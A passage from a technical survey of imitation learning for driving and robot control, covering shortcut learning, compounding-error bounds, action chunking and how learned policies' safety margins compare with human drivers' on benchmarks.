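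The planned distance depended heavily on the car's recent speed. On 120 recorded clips of unusual events, removing the motion history changed the planned distance about 12 times as much as blanking out the cameras. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, since any planner needs the car's speed to work out how far it will travel. Another test gives better evidence. When a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead was turned from facing along the lane to standing across it, the share of written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m.

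Withholding the speed may not be enough to fix this. Cercola and colleagues also tested VaVAM, a model with no explicit speed input, and it collided in closed-loop tests at the same rate as Alpamayo-1.5. A third model, Senna, chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not there was a hazard. These models differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify a shared cause. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested 13 models by changing the premises of a driving scene, and most either overreacted or kept their original path.

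Common benchmarks do little to expose the shortcut. Shang and colleagues compared planners on the NAVSIM driving benchmark. A small network that received only the car's own state scored 93.0 out of 100 for avoiding collisions that were its fault, while planners with cameras scored about 98. The small network did much worse at staying on the road, but its collision score shows that ordinary scenes seldom require a response to another vehicle.

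### When the expert knows more than the learner

In the examples so far, the real reason for braking was available to the policy. Sometimes it isn't. Let o be what the learner observes and u a fact that only the expert knows. The expert's action depends on both, but the best the learner can do is to average over u:

π(a | o) = Σᵤ p(u | o) π_E(a | o, u)

Here π_E is the expert's policy and p(u | o) is the probability of each hidden fact u given the observation o. If o carries no information about u, the learner cannot tell when to take the preparatory action, no matter how many recordings it trains on.

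Suppose the driver passes the van at 8 m/s on the half of days when they know that children are playing nearby, and at 13 m/s on the other days. The camera images look the same on both kinds of day. A policy trained with squared error will pass at the average, 10.5 m/s, every time. If a child steps out 18 m ahead, as in the earlier example, the policy needs 18.4 m to stop and hits the child at about 2 m/s. A policy that reproduces the full distribution will choose 8 m/s on half of all days, regardless of whether children are nearby.

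Whether a policy can learn to slow down depends on why the driver slowed. If the driver slows for every van that blocks the view, the reason is visible in the image. If the driver saw a child run behind the van three seconds ago, a single image will not show it, but a policy with a few seconds of history could learn the connection. If the driver knows the street, the policy would need an input that stands in for that knowledge, such as a map or the time of day. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a general test that uses a diagram of what influences what to determine whether imitation is feasible when the expert and the learner sense different things.

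History helps only if the policy uses it correctly. Swamy (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied cases where the hidden fact gradually becomes clear during an episode. A policy cloned from fixed recordings treats its own past actions as though the expert had chosen them. If it is still doing 13 m/s as it reaches the van, its history resembles the recordings in which the expert knew that no children were nearby, which favours keeping that speed. In Swamy's experiments on several continuous control tasks, cloned policies did worse with history than without it, while methods that also trained on the learner's own behaviour used the history to identify the hidden fact. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the analysis to hidden facts that change during an episode, as when a child runs behind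 the van during the approach.

Simulated experts can have far more hidden knowledge than human ones. Researchers who use the CARLA driving simulator often train learners on recordings of a program that reads the exact position and speed of every road user, including those that the learner's cameras can't see. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) points out two consequences. The program brakes for pedestrians who are out of sight, which teaches the learner to brake for no visible reason. It also passes other vehicles with minimal safety margins, because it has no uncertainty to allow for. A learner that copies those margins still has to estimate the other vehicles' speeds from camera images.

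Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the expert so that it ignored road users outside the learner's view, drove more slowly in the dark and in heavy rain, and left more room for oncoming traffic when turning. They trained the same network on the same amount of data. The network's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark of long routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on a benchmark of short routes. The expert itself drove no better than before. Because the new expert was both easier to predict and more cautious, the result doesn't show which change helped more.

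### What perfect imitation would require

A supporter of imitation learning could accept all of these examples and reply that they describe weak models and thin data. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the expected loss on an observation is

E[−log π(a | o)] = H(π_E) + D_KL(π_E ‖ π)

The first term, H, measures how varied the expert's actions are, and the policy can't change it. The second term measures the difference between the expert's and the policy's action distributions and is zero only when they are identical. A policy that reaches zero everywhere slows for the van as often and as much as the expert does. The symmetry of the loss then doesn't matter, because the policy makes no errors in either direction.

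The reply is mathematically correct, and the results of Agarwal and colleagues give it some practical support. However, the reply assumes that the network can represent the expert's whole distribution, which a network that outputs a single average speed can't. It also assumes that training gets close to the optimum even in rare frames, and that the learner has all the information the expert used.

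More data also can't fix a learning problem whose best solution is unhelpful. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a small network that corrects a larger robot policy receives that policy's action as an input, its best solution is to cancel the action and imitate the human operator from scratch, however many examples it has. In a simulated task, the larger policy succeeded 57.5% of the time alone, 95% with a correcting network that didn't see its action, and 40% with one that did. Imitating the operator from scratch might also work with unlimited corrections, but the network had only a small number to learn from.

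The most demanding assumption is that the data cover the relevant observations. Training averages the loss over situations the expert encountered, so situations the expert never reached don't affect it. Two policies can therefore match an expert perfectly at a gap of 45 m and behave completely differently at 12 m. Sobol Mark and colleagues add that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations cover a smaller fraction of longer histories.

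Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, for moments when a car was still driving fast toward a stationary obstacle in its path. They found only a few frames, because human drivers had usually slowed down or moved over long before.

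## How small errors use up a margin

A cloned policy usually loses its safety margin through small errors that compound as it drifts away from the states the expert visited, rather than through one bad action. If an expert drives past a row of parked cars with half a metre to spare, a policy that copies the expert can drift half a metre towards the cars before it hits one. How long the margin lasts depends on how large each new error is and on whether later actions correct it or add to it.

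### After the first disagreement

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, assumed the worst about what happens afterwards, and found that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Consider a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every step spent scraping along a parked car. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states in the expert's own runs. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) the expert's, then

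J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

To see why, let εₜ be the probability of a disagreement at step t, and imagine the policy and the expert starting from the same state with the same luck. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states and pay the same costs. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most εₜ. After it, the policy may be in states where nobody has measured its error, so the bound charges it the maximum of 1 for each of the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. Adding up over all steps gives

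extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

One factor of T counts the chances to go wrong, and the other counts the steps for which the policy may stay wrong.

If a policy makes ten decisions a second and disagrees with the expert once in a thousand, the bound allows up to 10 costly steps over 10 seconds (T = 100) and up to 1,000 over 100 seconds, which is every step of the drive. The number of costly steps can't exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε.

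Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a problem in which mistakes spread. A learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. During training it sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last answer, so one mistake makes the following answers wrong until another mistake cancels it. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 items, their formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong answers, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not spread.

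Ross and colleagues also give a better bound for tasks in which an expert could repair the damage. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If ε now measures how often the policy disagrees with the expert in the states that the policy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε. The proof replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time, and each replacement adds at most u times the probability of a disagreement. With half a metre to spare, an expert who takes over after a small steering error can straighten up, so u is small. With 1 cm to spare, the same error may make a collision unavoidable, and u can be as large as T. Behaviour cloning controls the error only in the expert's states, so this bound gives it no guarantee. DAgger can obtain a guarantee because it trains on the states that the learner reaches.

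Both bounds count any difference in action as a disagreement. That makes sense for a discrete choice, such as left or right, but pedal position is continuous, and a policy that outputs 0.301 when the expert pressed 0.300 counts as disagreeing. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a case in which a learner estimates a function from n exact samples. The learner's error can shrink to about 1/n, but its estimate almost never equals the true value exactly, so ε is 1 however good the policy is.

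For discrete actions, later results show error growing more slowly than T². Simchowitz and colleagues cite Foster, Block and Misra (2024), who showed that in some settings, with the log-likelihood loss, the error need not grow with the length of the task. Engineers can make continuous actions discrete by rounding them, but the rounding introduces errors. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, proved that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with the length of the task if the dynamics are stable and the policy is smooth enough. In the hard cases that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, rounding errors can grow exponentially.

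### Whether a deviation grows or shrinks

Let e(t) be how far the policy's car has drifted from the expert's path towards the parked cars after t steps, in metres. Suppose each step adds a new error of 1 cm and multiplies the existing deviation by a factor a:

e(t+1) = a · e(t) + 0.01

Starting from zero, the deviation develops as follows.

| a | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps | Half-metre margin gone |
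|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 m | 0.09 m | 0.10 m | never |
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.25 m | 0.50 m | at step 50 |
| 1.05 | 0.13 m | 0.48 m | 2.09 m | at step 26 |

With a = 0.9, the deviation settles at 0.1 m, where each step removes as much deviation as it adds. With a = 1, the errors add up, and with a = 1.05, each error also grows by 5% per step.

A wider margin helps much less when deviations grow. If the expert had left a metre, the policy with a = 1 would last 100 steps instead of 50, but the policy with a = 1.05 only 37 instead of 26. Halving the new error to 5 mm would have the same effect.

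The example is pessimistic in assuming that every error is towards the parked cars. If errors were equally likely to go either way, they would mostly cancel when a = 1, and the typical deviation would take about 2,500 steps to reach half a metre, compared with about 57 steps when a = 1.05.

The factor a depends on both the car and the policy. A car that is 10 cm too far to the right stays there until the policy corrects it, so a policy that ignores the car's position has a = 1. A policy that corrects a tenth of the deviation at each step has a = 0.9. One that steers slightly the wrong way, adding 5% to the deviation at each step, has a = 1.05.

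Recordings made under nominal conditions barely distinguish these policies. When a careful expert strays 1 cm from the intended path and corrects a tenth of the deviation, the expert moves 1 mm back toward the path. The policy with a = 1.05 would move 0.5 mm further away. The two differ by 1.5 mm, far less than the new 1 cm error that the policy makes at every step. Recordings of a steadier expert therefore show less about how to correct a deviation.

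The controller that carries out a policy's commands also affects how often the policy fails. Many robot policies output a target position, which a proportional-derivative (PD) controller turns into motor torques. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) bounds the failure rate by the policy's error on held-out recordings multiplied by an amplification factor. This factor depends on the controller's gains, which set how strongly it responds to position and speed errors. A policy with a higher prediction error can therefore fail less often if the gains amplify its errors less, and the paper cites experiments by Bronars and colleagues in which such gains improved success.

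### When the recordings leave out the correction

Simchowitz and colleagues asked whether a stable system and a competent expert are enough to keep deviations from growing. In their setting the expert is deterministic and smooth, so its action changes gradually with the state. The system is stable in a strong sense. For any two runs with states x and x′ and actions u and u′,

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ C ρᵗ ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ C ρᵗ⁻ᵏ ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

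with C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1. Past differences between the two runs, in starting point or in action, fade exponentially, much as they do in the recursion when a = 0.9. This holds both when the expert is in control and when nobody is.

Even so, in some problems of this kind, a policy's errors grow exponentially. Let δ be the error that a good learning method can reach on the expert's own states. On the worst of these problems, a policy acting on its own for T steps does worse than the expert by at least a constant times 1.05^T δ, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result applies to every method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction, provided the resulting policy is smooth, acts on the current state alone, and adds the same randomness, if any, in every state.

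The proof uses two systems that produce identical recordings. Near the target, the expert's recordings never vary along one coordinate of the state, but a small error elsewhere can push the learner off course along that coordinate. The learner's action in response is k times the deviation. For one choice of the construction's parameter, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 + k in system A and by −0.95 + k in system B. The expert in system A uses k = −1.2, which removes the deviation in one step but would multiply it by −2.15 in system B. A learner that can't tell the systems apart does best with k = −0.125, but the deviation still grows by 7.5% per step in both.

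Both systems are stable when left alone, so taking no action would be safe. But the learner is supposed to imitate the expert, whose recorded actions cancel the interaction between coordinates that keeps system A stable. Reversing a car is roughly similar. A driver reversing in a perfectly straight line holds the wheel straight with or without a trailer, but must first turn the wheel the opposite way from usual to correct a drifting trailer.

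Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this type. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out recordings fell, but it got worse at controlling the system. Random actions did better than any learned policy because the system damped the deviations those actions caused.

These are worst cases, and the proof doesn't show that cars or robot arms are among them. The argument also depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, because a learner that knew them could reject every policy that made deviations grow.

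The lower bound is even worse for systems that are unstable without control. It is a constant times 2^T δ, again up to a ceiling, and it holds for any policy learned from recordings alone, including one with memory, abrupt responses or elaborate randomness. The expert controls the system so well that its recordings don't show the corrections a learner will need, and without them a small error can double at every step. In a one-dimensional system, a policy with memory could try a correction and reverse it if the deviation grew. The theorem therefore requires more dimensions as the task gets longer, so that there are too many possible corrections to try in time.

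More recordings of the same kind reduce δ but don't stop the doubling. If δ is inversely proportional to the number of recordings, keeping the same bound for ten more steps takes about a thousand times as many recordings.

### Recordings that show it

Plain behaviour cloning can avoid the problem if the expert's states are spread out enough. Simchowitz and colleagues require these states to cover a region in every direction at each step after the first, with a probability density that changes gradually. The expert must bring the system back from disturbances, though the system need not be stable on its own. The policy then does worse than the expert by at most an amount proportional to T times its error on the recordings, plus a term for states near the edge of the region.

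When the training data includes states on all sides of the path, a smooth policy can have a small average error only if it also learns how the expert's action changes from one side to the other. An expert 20 cm from the path beside the parked cars would steer back 2 cm per step, while a policy with a = 1.05 would move 1 cm further out. The 3 cm difference is now large enough for training to detect.

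Engineers can disturb an expert's actions so that the recordings show how the expert corrects deviations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed a method that adds random noise to each action as the machine carries it out, but records the action the expert intended. When half of the runs have noise of size σ and half have none, the policy's squared deviation from the expert's run is at most proportional to T/σ² times its squared error on the recordings, where T is the number of time steps in a run. This holds even for systems that are unstable without control, provided that the expert stabilises them and that the dynamics and policies are smooth.

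The noise pushes the system furthest in the directions where deviations grow most, so the recordings contain the clearest corrections where the policy most needs them. As a result, the unstable problems that no method can solve from ordinary recordings become manageable without an expert watching the learner's own runs.

When engineers add noise to an expert's actions, the results depend heavily on whether they record the intended actions or the noisy ones. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Zhang and colleagues found that a noise level that improved performance with intended actions was catastrophic with noisy ones. Training only on noisy runs also leaves an error that better fitting cannot remove, because the noise shifts those runs away from the normal path. With intended actions and enough noise, cloned policies did about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly, including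 DAgger.

According to the theory, noise should be as large as the smoothness of the system allows, but noise also reduces the expert's margin. An expert who keeps 50 cm from parked cars has only 30 cm left after a 20 cm disturbance towards them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform noise may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

### Acting on older observations

Action chunking can also slow the growth of errors without new data. The policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before using a new observation. Nearly all recent large robot policies work this way. Policies that choose one action at a time can do very badly. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), plain one-step cloning succeeded in 0.5% of attempts across 51 manipulation tasks, and the best of five modified versions succeeded in 9.8%.

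Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, explain part of the benefit of action chunking with a bound on how much a deviation can grow. Suppose a deviation of e in the state can change the policy's action by up to e, and both differences carry over fully into the next state. A policy that chooses one action at a time can then double the deviation at every step, so over T steps it can grow by a factor of 2^T. A policy that commits to k actions at a time bases all of them on the state at the start of the chunk, so each step adds at most e and the deviation is at most (k + 1)e when the chunk ends. Over T/k chunks, it can grow by a factor of (k + 1)^(T/k). For 20 steps and chunks of 10, that is 121 instead of about a million.

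Lazzati and colleagues proved the same bound for a policy that chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from k steps earlier, before the latest errors had built up, so the bound doesn't require acting less often. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, one-step policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%. Some of the gain arises instead because human operators pause and react late, and older observations predict such actions better.

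Delay explained only part of chunking's advantage. On a precise tool-hanging task, one-step policies succeeded 28.0% of the time, delayed policies 51.6% and chunked policies 75.2%. When Lazzati and colleagues chose the delay at random at each step, success rose to 71.8%. They conclude that chunking also works like averaging several predictors, each of which learned to predict the action from an observation of a different age.

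Under stronger assumptions, chunking can stop the growth. Suppose that each new plan triples the deviation and that the system then shrinks it by 10% per step. A policy that replans at every step multiplies the deviation by 2.7 each time. One that carries out 11 actions before replanning multiplies it by 3 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.94, so the deviation shrinks from chunk to chunk. Zhang and colleagues proved a more general result, that a long enough chunk keeps the policy's error within a constant factor of its error on the recordings, however long the task. Their proof requires the system to be stable on its own, which they argue is typical of robot arms whose low-level controllers track target positions. On HalfCheetah, which lacks this stability, chunking made performance much worse.

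In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether deviations shrink. In 12 simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal disturbed a single action by about as much as a policy's typical error, replayed the following actions unchanged, and compared the result with an undisturbed run. Over 24 steps, the median growth rate was between 0.6% and 2.6% per step, depending on the task and the source of the states. The deviation clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of states on any task. Growth of 2.6% per step would use up the earlier example's half-metre margin in 33 steps.

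Most of the growth came in the first few steps, after which the deviation levelled off, so a constant a is only a rough description. On a simple lifting task, Goyal found that the deviation grew fast enough to double within the measurement window in 70% of states when the window was 8 steps, but in only 21% when it was 24 steps. A deviation that levels off stops using up the margin but doesn't restore what was lost. Letting the policy replan at every step often removed the clear growth but rarely shrank the deviation. Goyal suggests training policies explicitly on disturbed states.

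Chunking also delays the response to outside hazards. A driving policy that carries out chunks of eight actions at ten per second cannot respond to anything new for up to 0.8 seconds. If a child steps out from behind the van just after a chunk begins, a car moving at 13 m/s travels about 10 m closer before the policy can respond.

### Close to the expert, but how far from failure?

Like the training loss, the bounds measure distance from the expert rather than from the hazard, and they treat errors away from danger the same as errors towards it. Suppose a theorem guarantees an average deviation of at most 0.1 m. By Markov's inequality, the chance of a deviation of 0.5 m or more is then at most 20%, because more frequent deviations of that size would push the average above 0.1 m. If the expert had left only 0.15 m beside the parked cars, the upper bound on the chance of using up the margin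 would be 67%. The guarantee is the same in both cases, so someone has to measure the expert's margin separately before using it to bound the risk of a collision.

The bounds for continuous actions apply to distances between runs or to costs that change gradually with the state, but a collision is abrupt. Ross and Bagnell's bound allows a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact, though only under the assumption that any disagreement with the expert may lead to the worst outcome.

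The theorems also assume that the learner starts in the same kinds of state as the expert, and they apply to errors the learner itself introduces. A car that cuts in and reduces a 45 m gap to 12 m uses up most of the margin before the policy has made any mistake. Disturbing the expert by a few centimetres would not show the policy how to drop back when the gap is only 12 m.

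## Learned and human margins compared in ordinary traffic

In ordinary traffic, a model trained on human driving can keep gaps similar to those of human drivers and still crash far more often. Error bounds limit how far the model strays from the expert it imitates, but they don't show how much of the expert's safety margin it keeps. Researchers check this by running the model in recorded or simulated traffic and measuring its distance from other vehicles.

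### How to compare margins

Headway depends on the traffic as well as the driver, so a fair comparison needs similar scenes. A policy that drives on empty roads will have longer headways than commuters in a jam, even if it is no more careful. Siebinga and colleagues therefore take every example of one manoeuvre, such as a lane change to the left, and start the model from the same position as each human. They advise against selecting examples by speed or similar details, because this removes the variety that the model has to handle.

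They then sort the model's runs by outcome and compare margins only where the model did something that people also do. This excludes runs that end in a crash, so the remaining runs can make the model look safer than it is.

The safety margin between two cars in the same lane is usually measured by headway and inverse time to collision (TTC), and plotting one against the other shows how the margin changes over time. During steady following, a human driver's position on this plot moves back and forth around a preferred point. When the driver is about to overtake, it moves towards shorter headway and higher inverse TTC until the car crosses the lane line.

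Where paths cross, as at a roundabout, researchers often use post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. If an oncoming car clears the crossing area at 10.0 s and a turning car enters it at 11.2 s, the PET is 1.2 s. The gaps of 2.26 s and 1.50 s in the Swedish left-turn experiment were margins of this kind. Unlike TTC, PET requires no assumption about what either driver will do next, but researchers can calculate it only after the second vehicle has entered. It also doesn't show whether either driver had to brake hard to avoid a collision.

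Comparing gaps and closing speeds separately can hide a difference in TTC, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Suppose people spend half their time 15 m behind a car moving at their own speed and half 60 m behind a car they are closing on at 6 m/s. Their TTC never falls below 10 s. A policy that spends half its time 60 m behind a car at equal speed and half 15 m behind a car it is closing on at 6 m/s has the same distributions of gaps and closing speeds, but its TTC falls to 2.5 s.

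A single score for the difference between two distributions can also hide the dangerous cases. Yan, Zou and colleagues, in *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism*, use the Hellinger distance, among other measures. It is 0 when distributions P and Q are identical and 1 when they don't overlap:

D_H(P, Q) = (1/√2) √( Σₓ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² )

Suppose people have a PET below one second in 0.1% of encounters and a policy does in 1%. The policy comes that close ten times as often, but the distance is only 0.05 if the comparison just divides encounters at one second. If the comparison instead divided them at the human median, moving 7% of all encounters from above the median to below it would give about the same distance. Researchers interested in safety therefore have to examine the closest encounters separately and count the crashes.

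### What a pass mark leaves out

Driving benchmarks often reduce time to collision (TTC) to a pass or a fail. nuPlan tests planners in closed loop on recorded city traffic, while NAVSIM scores short plans without letting other traffic react. In both, the TTC check assumes that road users keep their current speed and heading, and fails the planner if its car would hit another within about a second.

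A car that is 11 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s passes this check with a TTC of 1.1 s. A human driver with a reaction time of one second would be 1 m from the other car when they started to brake. The car tailgating at 12 m in the earlier example also passes, because its TTC is infinite. Two policies can therefore have the same score even if one keeps five times the other's TTC in every encounter.

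NAVSIM combines the TTC result with progress, comfort and other scores into a total. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Lao Siji* that complex planners have reached totals near human performance, but that these totals only weakly reflect how well a planner drives in closed loop. The planner DrivoR had the highest total in their comparison, 93.7 out of 100, but scored zero in 217 of 433 scenes in their closed-loop test. In 55 of those 217 scenes, it was at fault in a front collision. Some of these failures may have occurred because DrivoR had not trained on the simulator's reconstructed images.

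Stopping can also improve a TTC score, because a stationary car doesn't close on the car ahead. HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark, reports TTC separately. Of the seven models tested on it, the highest TTC score, 0.792 out of 1, went to the version of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, that its developers ship. The other models scored between 0.473 and 0.743. But openpilot also completed the smallest share of its routes, 0.217, because it often stalled.

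### Human gaps and frequent crashes

In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that matched the gaps human drivers keep but crashed often. They fitted several driver models to highD, a set of vehicle tracks that drones recorded over German motorways, then let each model control the traffic on a simulated three-lane road.

To compare the gaps with the recordings, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

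D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P is the human distribution and Q the model's, and a lower value means a closer match.

| Driver | Median gap | Divergence from human gaps | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in highD | 33.7 m | – | – |
| Simple cloned network | 41.1 m | 0.013 | 63.13% |
| Cloned network with history | 58.2 m | 0.053 | 44.60% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 63.7 m | 0.219 | 0.06% |
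| Random accelerations | 17.8 m | 0.031 | 98.17% |

The simple cloned network, which learned to predict acceleration from the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, came closest to the human gaps but had a crash rate of 63%. The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets acceleration from speed, gap and closing speed, almost never crashed, but fewer than a quarter of its gaps were shorter than the human median. Vehicles that accelerated at random, forwards and sideways, matched the human gaps better than the formula did.

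The divergence formula explains part of this odd result. It weights each gap by how often people keep it, so gaps that nobody keeps add nothing to the divergence. A policy that spends 10% of its time at such gaps and otherwise behaves exactly like people has a divergence of only log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. This is half the value for the Intelligent Driver Model, which scores poorly mainly because it rarely keeps the short gaps that are common on motorways. Random driving scores well because it produces many short gaps.

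The cloned network's accelerations were a clearer sign of trouble because their standard deviation was 1.65 m/s², about five times the 0.32 m/s² for human drivers.

These crash rates don't measure how often one cloned car would crash among careful human drivers. In the simulation, the same model drove the surrounding vehicles, so one car's mistake could put another in a situation the model hadn't learned to handle. The simple network was also small and had no memory of earlier observations. The network with history crashed less often, but still far more often than the formula.

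### Adding rules to prevent crashes

Yan and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a larger model to simulate a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Their simulator, NeuralNDE, uses a transformer network to predict the movements of all vehicles from their tracks over the previous five time steps, which are 0.4 s apart. Besides ordinary imitation, they used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to distinguish simulated tracks from real ones. This discourages unrealistic behaviour, such as drifting off the road.

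The simulated speeds and distances between vehicles closely matched the recordings, as did the distance at which drivers gave way at the entrance. SUMO, a widely used rule-based traffic simulator, matched that give-way distance much less closely. However, vehicles controlled by the imitation network alone could crash unrealistically often, which Yan and colleagues attribute to the shortage of dangerous situations in the training data.

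Yan and colleagues therefore added two components that act while the simulator runs. A conflict critic checks whether the network's next step would contain a crash. If so, it lets the crash happen with a certain probability and otherwise passes the step to a safety mapping network, which changes the vehicles' movements to avoid it. They trained the mapping network on a physical rule in which a repulsive force pushes apart two vehicles about to collide. They report that the mapping network reduced errors such as the excess crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

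With these additions, the simulated vehicles had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. This isn't evidence that the network learned to avoid crashes as people do, because Yan and colleagues adjusted the critic until the two rates agreed. After each simulation, they updated its acceptance probability p:

new p = old p × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate)

If a probability of 0.02 produced twice the real crash rate, for example, they would try 0.01 next. They then set a separate probability for each type of crash, so that side impacts, sideswipes and rear-end collisions occurred in realistic proportions.

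Near misses are better evidence, because Yan and colleagues did not tune the critic to match them. The simulated distributions of PET and of distances below 10 m were both close to the real ones. But these results come from the whole system, including the mapping network. When that network prevents a crash, the vehicles may still pass very close to each other, so some of the simulated near misses may be crashes that the imitation network would have caused on its own.

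Finding an excess of crashes also takes a lot of driving. At the real roundabout's crash rate, the chance of driving 1,000 km without a crash is 89%. For a policy that crashed ten times as often, the chance would still be 30%. Yan and colleagues estimated their crash statistics from about 15,000 hours of simulation.

### Accurate predictions that come too close

Models that predict other drivers' movements can have the same weakness. *Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested three models on recordings from two American motorways. Each received three seconds of a vehicle's track and predicted the next five. One was a recurrent neural network that took nearby vehicles into account. Another combined candidate paths and checked them for collisions. The simplest predicted each vehicle separately with a physical model of motion.

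When one vehicle is clearly due to reach the merging point sooner, it goes first. All three models matched this pattern with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Even the model that ignored other vehicles matched it, so reproducing the pattern requires accurate speeds and positions but not an understanding of how drivers make room for each other. The models were less successful with the lane changes that people make to let somebody join the motorway.

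Srinivasan and colleagues measured how close the predicted vehicles came to others by adding a 0.3 m border to each vehicle and counting overlaps. The models generally had more overlaps than people, although the rates were below 1%. The recurrent network had the lowest position error after five seconds, 4.5 m compared with 5.6 m and 6.2 m for the other models, but it did poorly on the overlap measure in merging traffic on the more congested road.

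These overlaps don't necessarily mean that the models had learned to drive closer. An error of 4.5 m is about the length of a car, and in dense traffic an error that size in any direction is enough to make a vehicle overlap its neighbour. The surrounding vehicles also followed their recorded paths, so they couldn't move away from the predicted vehicle as real drivers might.

### Shorter margins during lane changes

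Siebinga and colleagues found that learned drivers could also keep shorter margins than humans when they did not crash. They tested an earlier model by Sadigh and colleagues, which uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from a person's driving instead of copying the person's actions.

Siebinga and colleagues took 5,581 lane changes to the left from 57 of the highD recordings and tried to fit a separate simulated driver, or agent, to each. The fitting procedure failed in 2,302 cases. In 97% of these, it tended strongly towards rewarding departures from the desired speed, which the researchers had set to the driver's highest recorded speed. Each of the other 3,279 agents then drove in the scene it had learned from and was given the exact future movements of the surrounding vehicles.

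| Outcome | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind another car | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

No human in these recordings collided or left the road, but more than 40% of the agents did, even though the test conditions favored them.

The agents that changed lanes did so later and closer than people. When they crossed the lane line, their mean inverse TTC was 0.47 per second and their mean headway was 0.85 s, compared with 0.19 per second and 1.05 s for the humans. At the average speed in the recordings, 29.7 m/s, these figures correspond to a human 31 m behind a slower car and closing at 6 m/s, and an agent 25 m behind and closing at 12 m/s. If both braked at 6.6 m/s², the agents' limit, the human would still be 28 m behind the slower car when their speeds matched, and the agent would be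 14 m behind.

The differences were statistically significant across 1,076 matched pairs, but were only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Many agents must therefore have had margins within the human range. A minority of very late lane changes may account for much of the difference in the averages.

Most agents that stayed in their lane tailgated the car ahead, while human followers moved back and forth around a preferred gap. However, the human followers came from other parts of highD. The agents learned only from drivers who were about to change lane, so they had no example of a driver who chose to stay behind.

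Siebinga and colleagues blame the reward function, which has four terms designed by hand:

R = θ₁ · speed + θ₂ · lane keeping + θ₃ · road edge + θ₄ · collision

Learning sets the weights θ but can't change the reward terms. The collision term depends on the distance to another car, not on the closing speed. A person who moves into a busy left lane enters the area where this term is large. With these four terms, the only way to explain the move is to give collisions a low weight. The resulting agent still loses some reward by moving left, so it stays in its lane, where the low collision weight lets it run into the car ahead.

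Another possible cause is the agent's planning horizon of five video frames, or 0.2 s. A driver may join a slow left lane to overtake a truck several seconds later, but that benefit comes too late to count in a 0.2 s plan. The short horizon could also delay braking. An agent closing at 12 m/s needs 11 m to match the speed of the car ahead, but its plan covers only the next 2.4 m of closing. It will brake in time only if the collision term is large enough to trigger braking while the gap is still at least 11 m.

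Siebinga and colleagues did not test a longer horizon, so they can't separate its effect from the reward's. They expect more demonstrations to help only slightly, because these would improve the reward's weights without changing its terms, and they suggest basing the collision term on time to collision instead. Behaviour cloning has no hand-made reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a cloned policy would change lanes.

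### Arriving before the human

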